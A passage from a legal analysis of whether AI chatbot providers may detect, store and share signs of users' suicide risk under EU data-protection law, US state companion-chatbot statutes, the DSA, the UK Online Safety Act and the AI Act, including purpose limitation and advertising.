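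A clinic could meet these conditions with a chatbot for its own patients. Its psychologists might read notes from several sessions before an appointment, and even a long-term score could be lawful if the treatment required one. But a company that runs a general chatbot has no contract with a health professional for the user's care. Its reviewers may have signed confidentiality agreements, but an agreement with an employer is not the duty of secrecy that Article 9(3) requires. Advice from clinicians does not change this. The mental-health experts who helped OpenAI design its safety summaries were not treating the people the summaries describe.

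### Substantial public interest

Article 9(2)(g) requires processing for a substantial public interest to be based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards for the people concerned. Few people would deny that preventing suicide is such an interest, but a provider can't decide on its own that its detector serves the public. The separate exception for public health, Article 9(2)(i), also requires a law with safeguards.

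The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 is an example of such a law. Paragraph 18 of Schedule 1 sets out a condition for safeguarding children and individuals at risk. It allows an organisation to process health data without consent to protect someone from physical, mental or emotional harm, or to protect their well-being, if this is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. This applies only if the person can't give consent, the organisation can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or asking for it would undermine the protection.

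Anyone under 18 meets the condition, but an adult does so only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, is suffering harm or at risk of it, and cannot protect herself because of her needs. A provider might reasonably suspect all this of an adult after weeks of worrying messages, but it has no such suspicion about the million users whose chats it has yet to scan. The woman in the running example might not qualify even on day 33, because losing a job and sleeping badly do not show that she needs care and support.

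Another condition in the same schedule covers confidential counselling, advice and support, but it suits a helpline better than a commercial chatbot whose staff may read flagged conversations and contact somebody else. The UK has since made Article 6 easier to satisfy too. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists safeguarding vulnerable people as a "recognised" legitimate interest, which an organisation can rely on without weighing it against the person's own interests. A UK provider that wants to protect teenagers therefore has a plausible ground under both Article 6 and Article 9, while an EU provider has to look for a national or EU statute that serves the same purpose.

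### Public posts and Samaritans Radar

Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In *Meta Platforms* the CJEU required a deliberate choice to make the information available to an unlimited number of people, for example through a privacy setting. Someone talking privately with a chatbot makes no such choice.

The argument should have been much stronger for Samaritans Radar, an app that the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in October 2014. A Twitter user who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The people whose tweets the app scanned had not agreed to this, did not know who was watching them, and at first could not opt out individually. Critics warned that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to learn when a victim was vulnerable.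 Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently.

The charity had argued that the tweets were public and that it was not the data controller. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, disagreed on the second point and concluded that the app was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force. It also warned that using public information unfairly can still break the law.

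The GDPR would probably lead to the same result. Someone who tweets that she is tired of being alone hasn't made public the conclusion that she may be suicidal. In *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (2024), the CJEU held that Meta could not process other data about a man's sexual orientation just because he had spoken about it publicly. A provider that adds its own inference to a public post is in a similar position to Meta's.

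The app could not easily rely on the UK's current safeguarding condition either. It scanned adults' posts before anyone had reason to suspect that those adults were at risk. It also sent alerts to people who had chosen to watch someone, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets the user at risk choose who is alerted. Because the user makes that choice, a provider can base Trusted Contact on explicit consent.

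### Facebook's suicide-prevention tool

In November 2017 Facebook announced that it would extend an automated suicide-prevention tool beyond the United States. The software looked for worrying patterns in posts and live videos, including comments from friends such as "Are you ok?" It sent possible cases to reviewers, who could offer support material or contact the emergency services. Facebook said the tool would eventually be available worldwide, except in the EU. Facebook gave no reason in the announcement, but press reports pointed to the EU's rules on sensitive data.

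None of the exceptions fits this tool well. Accepting Facebook's general terms was not explicit consent, most users were capable of consenting, and the reviewers were not their doctors. Some posts were public, but others were visible only to friends. The tool analysed each post as it appeared, without depending on a long-term profile, so it was close to in-session detection combined with a shared alert. A system that also stored a score for every user would have been harder to defend.

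A narrower version reached Europe. The BBC reported in November 2020 that Instagram, which belongs to the same company, had begun to detect posts about suicide and self-harm in the UK and the EU and to remove them or make them less visible. Elsewhere, Instagram also sent such posts to reviewers who could call for help, but it said data-protection concerns kept it from doing so in the UK and the EU. This is weak evidence about the law, because it reflects a company's caution rather than a ruling. The choice was also uncomfortable, because hiding a post protects other users but does little for the person who wrote it.

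### The exceptions applied to the four designs

The table assumes an ordinary commercial chatbot in the EU, except in the row on health care.

| Exception | 1. In-session detection | 2. Short-lived safety note | 3. Lasting risk score | 4. Shared alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Works for users who agreed before the chat | Works if they agreed to the note and its retention period | Weak, because a score with no end date or fixed use is hard to describe specifically | Works if the user chose the contact; doubtful for parental alerts that are on by default |
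| Vital interests | Only while the user is unable to consent | Hardly ever, because a note is for later use | No | Yes in a rare emergency, such as an overdose |
| Health care | Possible in a clinic's own service | Possible if staff under a duty of secrecy are responsible | Possible if treatment needs it | Possible to a treating clinician, but not to a friend |
| Substantial public interest | Needs a law that covers detection | Needs a law that also covers storage | Needs the same, and is the hardest to justify as proportionate | Needs a law that covers disclosure |
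| Manifestly made public | No | No | No | No |

The remaining exceptions are of little use for detection. The exception for legal claims could let a provider keep the relevant chats after a family sues over a user's death, but not scan conversations in case someone sues. The exception for scientific research again requires a basis in law. The one for non-profit bodies covers only those with political, philosophical, religious or trade-union aims, which leaves out most mental-health charities.

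### The Belgian decision on training

On 17 November 2026 Belgium's data-protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, published a decision on an app that lets people create their own chatbots. Users had complained that the company lacked a valid legal basis for using their data to train and run the chatbots. The authority ordered the app to comply with the GDPR but did not name it in the announcement, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

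The authority divided the conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. For ordinary data, it accepted legitimate interests as the basis for training. It found that the company had a legitimate need to make the chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, that users could reasonably expect their conversations to be used this way, and that the company had several safeguards. For sensitive data, the company needed explicit consent and did not have it.

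The authority also found that the company had not told users enough about either kind of data. The company corrected its privacy policy for ordinary data during the proceedings. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to bring its use of sensitive data, and its information about that use, into line with the GDPR. If it misses the deadline, it must pay 1,000 euros a day for each of the two failings. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

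This decision concerned model training, which uses many people's conversations to improve the model and does not require the company to learn anything about a particular user. A risk detector exists to reach a conclusion about an individual user. The authority's acceptance of legitimate interests for training therefore can't justify a risk profile. Its reasoning on expectations does not carry over easily either, since someone who expects a company to improve its chatbot may not expect it to assess their mental health.

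The other half of the decision, on sensitive data, is more relevant. In it, the Autorité de protection des données treated data from which a company can infer someone's health as sensitive. Every suicide-risk label is therefore sensitive, and a provider that stores them cannot rely on the half about ordinary data. A safety purpose might allow exceptions that product improvement does not, but the provider would still have to find one that fits.

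The division is also hard to reconcile with the rule on mixed data in *Meta Platforms* unless the company can separate health data from other data. To do that, it must first detect which messages concern health, and that detection itself uses health data.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add two exceptions to Article 9. One covers biometric identity checks that remain under the person's own control. The other covers the development and operation of AI systems and models, and at first sight it would solve the provider's problem. A new Article 88c would also help under Article 6 by confirming that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest.

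The conditions in the Commission's text make the AI exception much less useful for risk detection. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they found some in their training data or in the system, they would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. These conditions suit a developer that can't remove every mention of illness from an enormous training set, but not a provider that deliberately looks for health data and wants it to influence the chatbot's next reply. Sharing an alert would also disclose the data to a third party.

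An earlier, leaked draft would have helped such a provider far more. It limited much of the special protection to data that directly reveal sensitive information, so a mental-health risk that software inferred from remarks about sleep and work might have fallen outside Article 9. The Commission dropped that change from its proposal.

The Commission presented its GDPR amendments as technical, and so published no impact assessment for them. A temporary committee on fundamental rights in the Dutch parliament disagreed in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing* (2026), saying that the wider room for sensitive data in AI seemed to go beyond a technical change. It noted that the EDPB and the Dutch government also thought the package was more than technical, and recommended asking the Commission to explain why the amendments were necessary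 and proportionate. In a Tweede Kamer (2026) consultation, members of the GroenLinks-PvdA group opposed the two new exceptions outright, objecting to the use of sensitive data for identity checks and for training AI models.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that the Council kept both exceptions but proposed safeguards for them. The position would also clarify when companies have a lawful basis to use personal data for AI. It does not make the AI exception easier to use for profiling individual users, unless the final wording drops the duty to avoid and remove sensitive data.

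The European Parliament had not adopted its position by 24 November 2026, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. Providers therefore still have to work with the existing list in Article 9.

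## Checking whether other laws require or permit detection

Several US states require companies that run companion chatbots to detect suicidal users, but no EU law does. The GDPR's legal-obligation basis and its public-interest exception, Article 9(2)(g), both depend on EU or member-state law, so a duty under Californian law cannot justify analysing the health data of a user in France.

### Detection duties in four US states

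Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion-bot laws in September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT isn't obviously a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but this exemption probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT, since people also use it for many other things.

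Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so an assistant that never asks unprompted questions about emotional topics may fall outside the law.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026) use definitions close to California's. Connecticut also exempts a company that supplies a model to another firm, to the extent that the supplier does not solely decide how users encounter the model. The duty will therefore usually fall on a small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model.

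All four laws forbid a company to operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for responding to suicidal users, which must include referring them to crisis services. The details differ:

| State | What triggers the duty | What the operator must report | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | The protocol and, from July 2027, a yearly count of referrals | Injured users can sue |
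| Oregon | User input that consists of suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent" | The protocol and a yearly count of referrals | Injured users can sue |
| Washington | Suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, including eating disorders | The protocol and a yearly count of referrals | The attorney general and injured users |
| Connecticut | An expression "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence | The protocol only | The attorney general only |

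Connecticut's trigger is the narrowest. An official summary of an earlier version refers to any expression "indicating" a risk (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and the enacted text has "clearly" before that word. The woman in the running example, who writes on day 33 that she feels like a burden to her family, has not clearly indicated a risk of suicide. In the other three states, an operator could at least argue that she has not expressed suicidal thoughts.

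Oregon's law requires operators to detect input that consists of ideation or intent, and to refer a user who "expresses" it. Hanson argues that the reference to "intent" requires operators to analyse inferred signals, but this seems to overstate the duty. Someone who writes that she plans to end her life has expressed an intent, and software can detect it from that statement alone.

The laws are less clear about how good detection must be. Oregon and Connecticut require "evidence-based methods", California requires them for measuring suicidal ideation, and Washington requires "reasonable methods". FPF's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut does not define "evidence-based methods", and Hanson knows of no scalable, universally validated method outside clinical settings. An operator worried about falling short might therefore collect more data than it needs, to show that it made an effort.

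The reports don't require such data. SB 243 requires operators to report how many referrals their chatbots make, and an operator can add one to a running total at each referral without recording who received it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of the bill would instead have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to independent audits. Hanson expects missed cases to make such reports inaccurate, but a count of referrals can be accurate even if the detector misses half the people at risk, although it won't show how many people needed help.

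### Whether these laws require memory

None of the four statutes requires an operator to combine remarks from different sessions. Their definitions of a companion chatbot mention relationships across sessions, but the duty to refer someone depends on what the user expresses. Detection within a single session is enough for a first referral.

Oregon and Connecticut also require a second step, which may need a small amount of memory. In Oregon, the protocol must provide further intervention for a user who "continues to express" suicidal thoughts after a referral. In Connecticut, if the chatbot detects another clear sign of risk after the first referral, it must refer the user to mental health services in line with clinical best practice.

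Neither law sets a time limit. If a user receives a referral on Monday and writes something similar in a new session on Thursday, an operator that kept no record would treat Thursday's message as the first. Oregon's word "continues" may mean only the same conversation, but Connecticut's wording fits a return three days later just as well. A cautious operator would store the date of the referral for a short period. This safety note need not contain anything the user said, and it is much less intrusive than a risk score.

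New York already requires companion chatbots to detect and respond to signs of suicidal ideation. However, a law signed on 28 October 2026 prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental or physical health that it acquired in a previous session, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* adds that the restrictions cover users whose age the company has not confirmed, and that penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The two accounts differ on whether the law takes effect in January 2027 or six months after signing.

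Neither account mentions an exception for suicide prevention. If there is none, a chatbot in New York must react when a 15-year-old writes about suicide today but may not use what he wrote about it last week. The chatbot then could not use a cross-session risk profile of a minor, even if the company could lawfully store one.

California's new "Adam's Law" requires chatbot operators to notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that parents can also exclude "persistent memory" of earlier conversations, which could make the alerts less well informed.

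### US protection for inferred health data

HIPAA, the main US federal law on medical privacy, covers only certain health-care organisations, which leaves out most apps. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) was written to close that gap. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health status, including information that a company infers from non-health data by machine learning. The Act defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company collects health data when its software produces a risk label.

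A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the person has requested. The second ground is close to the one Korff proposed for the GDPR. The company needs separate consent to share the data unless sharing is necessary for a requested service. Users can withdraw consent and have their data deleted, including from backups.

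The Act is narrower than the GDPR in one respect. The Washington State Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy* explains that a purchase of non-prescription medicine becomes consumer health data only if the company draws an inference about the buyer's health. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU held that it is enough that somebody could draw one. For a chatbot provider, the difference matters mostly for raw conversations and ordinary memory. A message about a lost job is ordinary data in Washington until the provider's software uses it to assess suicide risk, after which both laws treat it as health data.

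From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots in Washington will have to detect suicidal ideation while complying with the restrictions on inferring it. Hanson calls this a collision and says that Connecticut's privacy law creates a similar problem. If the law forbids offering the chatbot without detection, the operator can reasonably argue that detection is necessary to provide the chatbot the user requested. This argument covers only identifying a suicidal remark and referring the user to help. The operator would need the user's consent to keep a lasting score or message her sister, because the chatbot law requires neither.

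### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and disseminates it to the public. A stand-alone chatbot is probably outside Article 28 because its chats are private. It is easier to argue that the article covers Snapchat's My AI, which is part of a social network. An app where users publish their own chatbot characters may be a platform for those characters, but it is unlikely to be one for the private conversations people have with them.

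Articles 34 and 35 go further, but they apply only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. A chatbot that searches the web could come under these rules as a search engine.

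Such a company might choose to detect suicidal users as one way to reduce the risk, but the DSA doesn't require it to. The company could also make the chatbot less likely to encourage dependence, test its replies or show helpline numbers more often. Article 8 rules out any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they store or transmit, so it is hard to interpret Article 35 as requiring a company to scan every conversation.

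Article 18 imposes a more specific duty on hosting services, which must inform the authorities if they suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, this could apply when a user threatens to kill a former partner. It wouldn't normally apply when a user threatens suicide, because suicide is not generally a crime in the EU.

### The UK Online Safety Act

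The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services and providers of pornography. Ofcom, which enforces it, explained in an open letter in November 2024 that this includes sites where users share chatbots they have made, and AI tools that search several websites. The Act as passed does not cover a one-to-one companion app that has neither feature.

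Services within the scope of the UK's Online Safety Act must protect children from content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. A provider can meet this duty by controlling what its chatbot writes to children, without building risk profiles from what their messages reveal. Extending the Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbots, as the UK government proposed in February 2026, would not by itself create a duty to identify users at risk. UK providers have less need of such a duty because the safeguarding condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 already permits some processing without consent.

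### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that pressed a newly unemployed user to spend her savings on the app might break this rule.

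A provider can comply with a rule against exploiting vulnerable users by not manipulating anybody, so it does not need to know who is vulnerable. Profiling users could even make exploitation more likely, because the provider would then have a list of those who are easiest to exploit.

The AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The meaning of a typed sentence is not such a characteristic, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices exclude systems that infer emotions from the content of written text from this definition. The definition does cover systems that infer emotions from the way a person types.

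The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers software that infers despair from a trembling voice, but not software that infers it from the words "I feel like a burden." If a provider offered both, only the voice system would face extra duties, including telling users about it, and a ban in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. This is an odd result, since the words may reveal far more than the voice. The GDPR's definition of health data does not distinguish between the two.

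### Whether any of these laws can lift the Article 9 ban

Article 35 of the DSA is the most plausible candidate. It is binding EU law, and legislators named mental well-being among the things very large services must protect. These services also undergo independent audits and Commission supervision, which a provider could present as the safeguards that Article 9(2)(g) requires. If the law requires a company to reduce a risk to people's lives, it seems strange to deny the company the information it needs to do that.

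The case against is more convincing. Article 35 does not mention health data, and it does not limit whose messages a provider may analyse, how long it may keep the results or who may read them. The audits check whether the company manages its risks but don't specifically protect individual users from a wrong or excessive profile. Because the provider chooses its own measures, it would be deciding for itself that the public interest justifies profiling, a decision that Article 9(2)(g) leaves to legislators. The DSA also states that it does not affect the GDPR.

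Article 28 offers even weaker support for detection, since it calls for a high level of privacy as well as safety and says that platforms need not process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The AI Act very likely offers none. Under recital 63, the Act does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data, including sensitive data, unless it specifically says so, and it has no such provision for detecting suicide risk.

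An EU or national legislature could fill this gap. Connecticut's statute would be a useful start because it defines the trigger and the response. A European version would also need a retention period and limits on who may read the results and what else the operator may do with them, all of which Connecticut's statute lacks. One country could pass such a law, but the EU's single-market rules would make it hard for Germany, for example, to impose a general duty on a provider established in Ireland.

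### One service under both sets of rules

A global provider can meet both sets of rules, because the US statutes require detection and referral but none clearly requires a stored profile. It would build in-session detection first and add other functions only where a law requires them or the user has agreed.

| Function | Users in the US | Users in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| In-session detection and referral | On for everyone in states that require it | On for users who gave explicit consent at sign-up |
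| Count of referrals | A running total for each state, with no user identifiers | Not needed for the US reports |
| Record of an earlier referral | A date kept briefly in Oregon and Connecticut; not used for minors in New York | Only with explicit consent that covers the record and its retention period |
| Lasting risk score | Not required; needs consent in Washington | Left out |
| Alert to another person | To parents where California requires it; otherwise by the user's choice | By the user's choice, with explicit consent |

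If EU users refuse consent, the provider can turn off the separate detector and stop keeping its records, but cannot stop the model itself from reading their messages.

This arrangement would do little for the woman in the running example, because no law in either place requires the provider to look for a pattern across sessions. If she wants the chatbot to notice such a pattern, she can agree to safety notes that are kept long enough to show it.

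## Fixing the purpose and judging later uses

A user who agrees to safety notes agrees to a particular use of them, and the provider can't later use them however it likes. The principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing incompatible with those purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) call the principle a cornerstone of the GDPR, but not an absolutely rigid prohibition, because a controller may change the purpose under narrow conditions. The most important of these is the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

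The purpose limitation principle limits a provider that wants to search ordinary chatbot memory for signs of suicide risk. It also limits a provider that already has a risk profile and wants to use it for something other than safety.

### How specific a purpose must be

The provider must decide on the purpose by the time it collects the data and state it clearly enough for users to understand. In a 2013 joint opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data-protection authorities listed "improving users' experience" and "IT-security purposes" among the purposes that are usually too vague without further detail. The opinion is older than the GDPR, but the GDPR kept the wording it interprets.

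"Improving safety" has the same weakness. It could mean blocking a request for malware, closing a spammer's account or scoring every user's state of mind, and a user who expects the first may be horrified by the last. "Personalisation" is also vague. It could mean remembering that a user is vegetarian or choosing which advertisements she sees. *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Snap's similarly broad notice for My AI mentioned improving the company's products as well as personalised advertising. The Cologne court held that clicking "Okay" on the notice was not valid consent.

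A better statement would be: "We look for signs of suicide risk across your chats so that the chatbot can answer more carefully and suggest crisis services." It says what the provider looks for and what it does with the results, so a user can tell that it doesn't cover the provider messaging her sister. A statement can also be too specific, because if the provider lists every technical step as a separate purpose, few users will read the list.

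### The Digi case

The leading judgment on compatibility concerns Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. According to Lexxion, Digi copied the data of about a third of its customers into a test database in April 2018, after a technical fault. It did not delete the copy once it had fixed the fault. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database and told Digi, which reported the breach to the Hungarian data-protection authority. The authority fined Digi and, according to GALA, took the view that the company had no legitimate purpose for the copy after correcting the errors.

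Digi challenged the decision, and the Hungarian court asked the CJEU whether making the copy had been compatible with the original purpose. In October 2022, the CJEU largely agreed with Digi on this point. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and errors in its customer database could disrupt the service those customers paid for, so the Court saw a specific link between the two purposes. It also thought customers could expect such a use, and nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive. Keeping the copy for longer than the tests required was a separate problem under the retention rules.

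Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that meeting even one of the criteria in Article 6(4) may be enough. That reading is risky for a chatbot provider because Digi had several factors in its favour. The judgment doesn't show that a close link would have been enough if the data had been sensitive and the use unexpected.

### Searching saved memories for signs of suicide risk

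Suppose the provider in the running example introduced memory only to personalise answers. By day 33 it has stored the woman's remarks about her sleep, her job and her family. The provider now decides to search every user's saved memories for signs of suicide risk. Unless consent or a suitable law covers this new purpose, Article 6(4) requires the provider to consider five factors.

The link between the purposes depends on what the provider means to do. A chatbot that remembers the lost job and answers her gently is using memory much as intended. Searching every account, including those of people who haven't opened the app for weeks, has little to do with answering anybody. It also differs from Digi's tests, because the chatbot can remember recipes without such a search.

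The context of collection, including the user's relationship with the provider, also counts against the search. She was talking in what seemed to be a private conversation, and she may not know what the system saved. In KIberblick's *Studie* (2026), real ChatGPT users had expressly asked for only 4% of the memory entries studied. People who don't know a record exists can hardly expect a provider to search it for suicide risk.

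The sensitivity of the data is a further difficulty. In the same study, 7% of the entries contained specially protected data, such as health data, and 35% of participants had health details in their memory. UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* adds that 52% of the entries described psychological characteristics. The study covered 2,050 entries from a small group of volunteers who donated their data, and OpenAI has since changed its memory system, so these numbers may not hold for ChatGPT users today. They still show that a lot of sensitive material can build up in a feature meant for convenience.

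The possible consequences include benefits and harms. A timely question or a helpline number might save the woman's life. But a mistaken flag could make the chatbot treat an ordinary complaint about tiredness as a crisis, and an alert shared with her sister could reveal something she wanted to keep private. Users who learn about the search may also stop mentioning their problems to the chatbot.

The remaining factor is safeguards, over which the provider has the most control. It can encrypt the results, store them apart from the user's name, limit who may open them and delete them soon. These measures reduce the harm but don't make users any more likely to expect the search.

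The search would probably fail the Article 6(4) test if it produced a lasting score or an alert to another person. A provider that used a short-lived note only to make the next reply more careful would have a reasonable but uncertain case.

### Why compatibility does not lift the Article 9 ban

Even if the search clearly passed the compatibility test in Article 6(4), that would not make it lawful, because the risk labels it produces are health data. Processing health data requires an exception under Article 9(2), and compatibility with an earlier purpose is not one of the exceptions listed there. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* also describes Article 6(4) as a compatibility test that is "neither an independent legal basis nor an opening clause".

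Article 6(4) requires controllers to consider whether the data fall into a special category. A provider could object that this requirement would be pointless if compatible reuse of health data were never allowed, but it still serves a purpose when an Article 9 exception covers the new use. For example, a clinic that wants to check the quality of its treatment may be able to rely on the health-care exception and must still consider how sensitive its records are.

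Her agreement to memory doesn't cover the search either. She may have explicitly agreed that the chatbot could remember her insomnia and use it to give better advice, but the search creates new health data, an assessment that she may be at risk of suicide, for a purpose she didn't agree to.

An ordinary commercial provider will therefore usually need explicit consent to the search, and with that consent, it doesn't need the compatibility test. In practice, the test has very little effect on suicide-risk detection in the EU. It matters more for ordinary data, such as a list of hobbies that the provider wants to use to try out a new version of memory.

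### Other uses of a risk profile

Suppose the provider has lawfully created a risk profile to help users in danger, and another department asks for it. In the table, the users are assumed to have consented only to the safety purpose.

| New use | Compatible with the safety purpose? | What Article 9 would require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No | At least separate explicit consent | Fails at once |
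| Keeping users in the app for longer | No | At least separate explicit consent | Fails at once |
| Insurance decisions | No | Separate explicit consent or a specific law | Fails at once |
| Training a general model | Doubtful | Separate explicit consent | Fails without that consent |
| Correcting errors in the risk detector | Probably, by analogy with Digi | Consent that also covers testing | Arguable |
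| Scientific research | Yes, if the required safeguards are in place | Explicit consent or a research law | Arguable |
| Police request | Not necessary if a proportionate EU or national law requires disclosure | An exception that covers the disclosure | Arguable for one person, but not for a list of all high-risk users |

Increasing engagement is the later use most likely to be mistaken for safety. A companion app's provider might send a lonely user more messages in the evening and describe them as support. If the provider chooses the evening because she is most likely to stay online then, it is using her distress against her interests. A reminder to take a break or call a friend could fall within the safety purpose, even if it leads her to close the app.

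An insurer could use the profile to raise the user's premium or refuse her cover because of remarks she made about sleep. If the provider goes bankrupt and sells its data, the same limits on purpose apply to the buyer.

The Belgian decision requires explicit consent for training on sensitive conversations, so a provider needs that consent before adding its risk profiles to the training data for its next general model. Checking why the detector wrongly flags people is closer to what Digi did, because it corrects the service for which the provider created the profiles. But if invented conversations would reveal the same error, the provider doesn't need to use real ones.

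### Advertising based on chats

On 24 August 2026, OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in Germany and 30 other European countries for adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Werbung bei ChatGPT*. Ayten Öksüz, a data-protection expert at a German consumer organisation, said the advertisements there were not yet personalised but could depend on the content of the current chat. On 1 October, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned about the data-protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots.

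Article 9 still applies when a system uses only the current chat and builds no long-term profile. If the woman asks about insomnia and the system shows her an advertisement for a sleeping aid, it has used health data to choose that advertisement. Pfitzer reports that Snap also argued that advertising in My AI was merely contextual, and still lost. A provider could keep advertisements out of such conversations, but its software would first have to recognise those conversations. Using a risk flag to suppress an advertisement is much easier to defend than using it to select one, but it still uses health data, and the provider should say so when it asks for consent.

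In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten warn that chatbots could sort people by emotional weakness and show advertisements for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps to those with insomnia or anxiety, though they give no documented case. They also argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA don't directly address this risk. Their claim about the GDPR goes too far, because purpose limitation and Article 9 together rule out such advertising without explicit consent. The DSA is stricter for online platforms, since Article 26(3) bans advertisements based on profiling with special-category data even with consent.

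Enforcement is a more convincing worry, because advertising companies can receive information without anyone selling a profile. Researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid tested nine chatbots and found that six of the websites passed information from conversations to tracking or advertising services, according to *KI-Chatbots schicken Inhalte aus Gesprächen an Tracking-Firmen*. In some cases this included a chat's automatic title, which can name an illness. F-NEWS's *KI-Dienste geben Chatdaten an Dritte weiter* notes that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed and that not every service received whole chats. Still, a provider that protects its risk notes may reveal much the same information in a title such as "Feeling like a burden".

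### Contractors who read chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to report in September 2026 that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading users' ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's replies. The contractors summarise what a user wanted and rate several possible replies from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential.

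Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors don't see usernames but do see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Information that ChatGPT stored to personalise one user's answers is thus used to improve answers for everyone.

OpenAI said it first runs the conversations through a filter that removes names, addresses and other identifying details, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some, especially in short chats. When Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked where OpenAI told users about this kind of review, the company did not answer. After the story appeared, it pointed to a page saying humans may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that makes chats eligible is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users,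 and turning it off does not apply retroactively, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Anthropic also uses human review, but told 404 Media that it does so for users who turn the setting on.

If OpenAI handles European chats in this way, the default setting is a serious weakness. It might be enough for ordinary data if the company properly informs users and relies on legitimate interests, but it can't count as explicit consent to the review of health data, which a summary of someone's memories may well contain. Removing the person's name doesn't solve the problem either. Constantin cites a CJEU judgment of September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them.

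This review is separate from OpenAI's safety checks, and its data should be separate too. A contractor judging whether a reply contains too many emojis doesn't need to know that the person who received it may be suicidal, so safety notes should never appear in the summary.

### Research and police requests

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research is not incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as replacing names with codes. A provider that wants to study whether its safety notes prevent suicides can therefore easily meet the compatibility requirement, but it still needs explicit consent or a research law to process the health data. The study of ChatGPT memory obtained its data more simply, by having its 80 participants request copies of their own data from OpenAI and donate them to the researchers.

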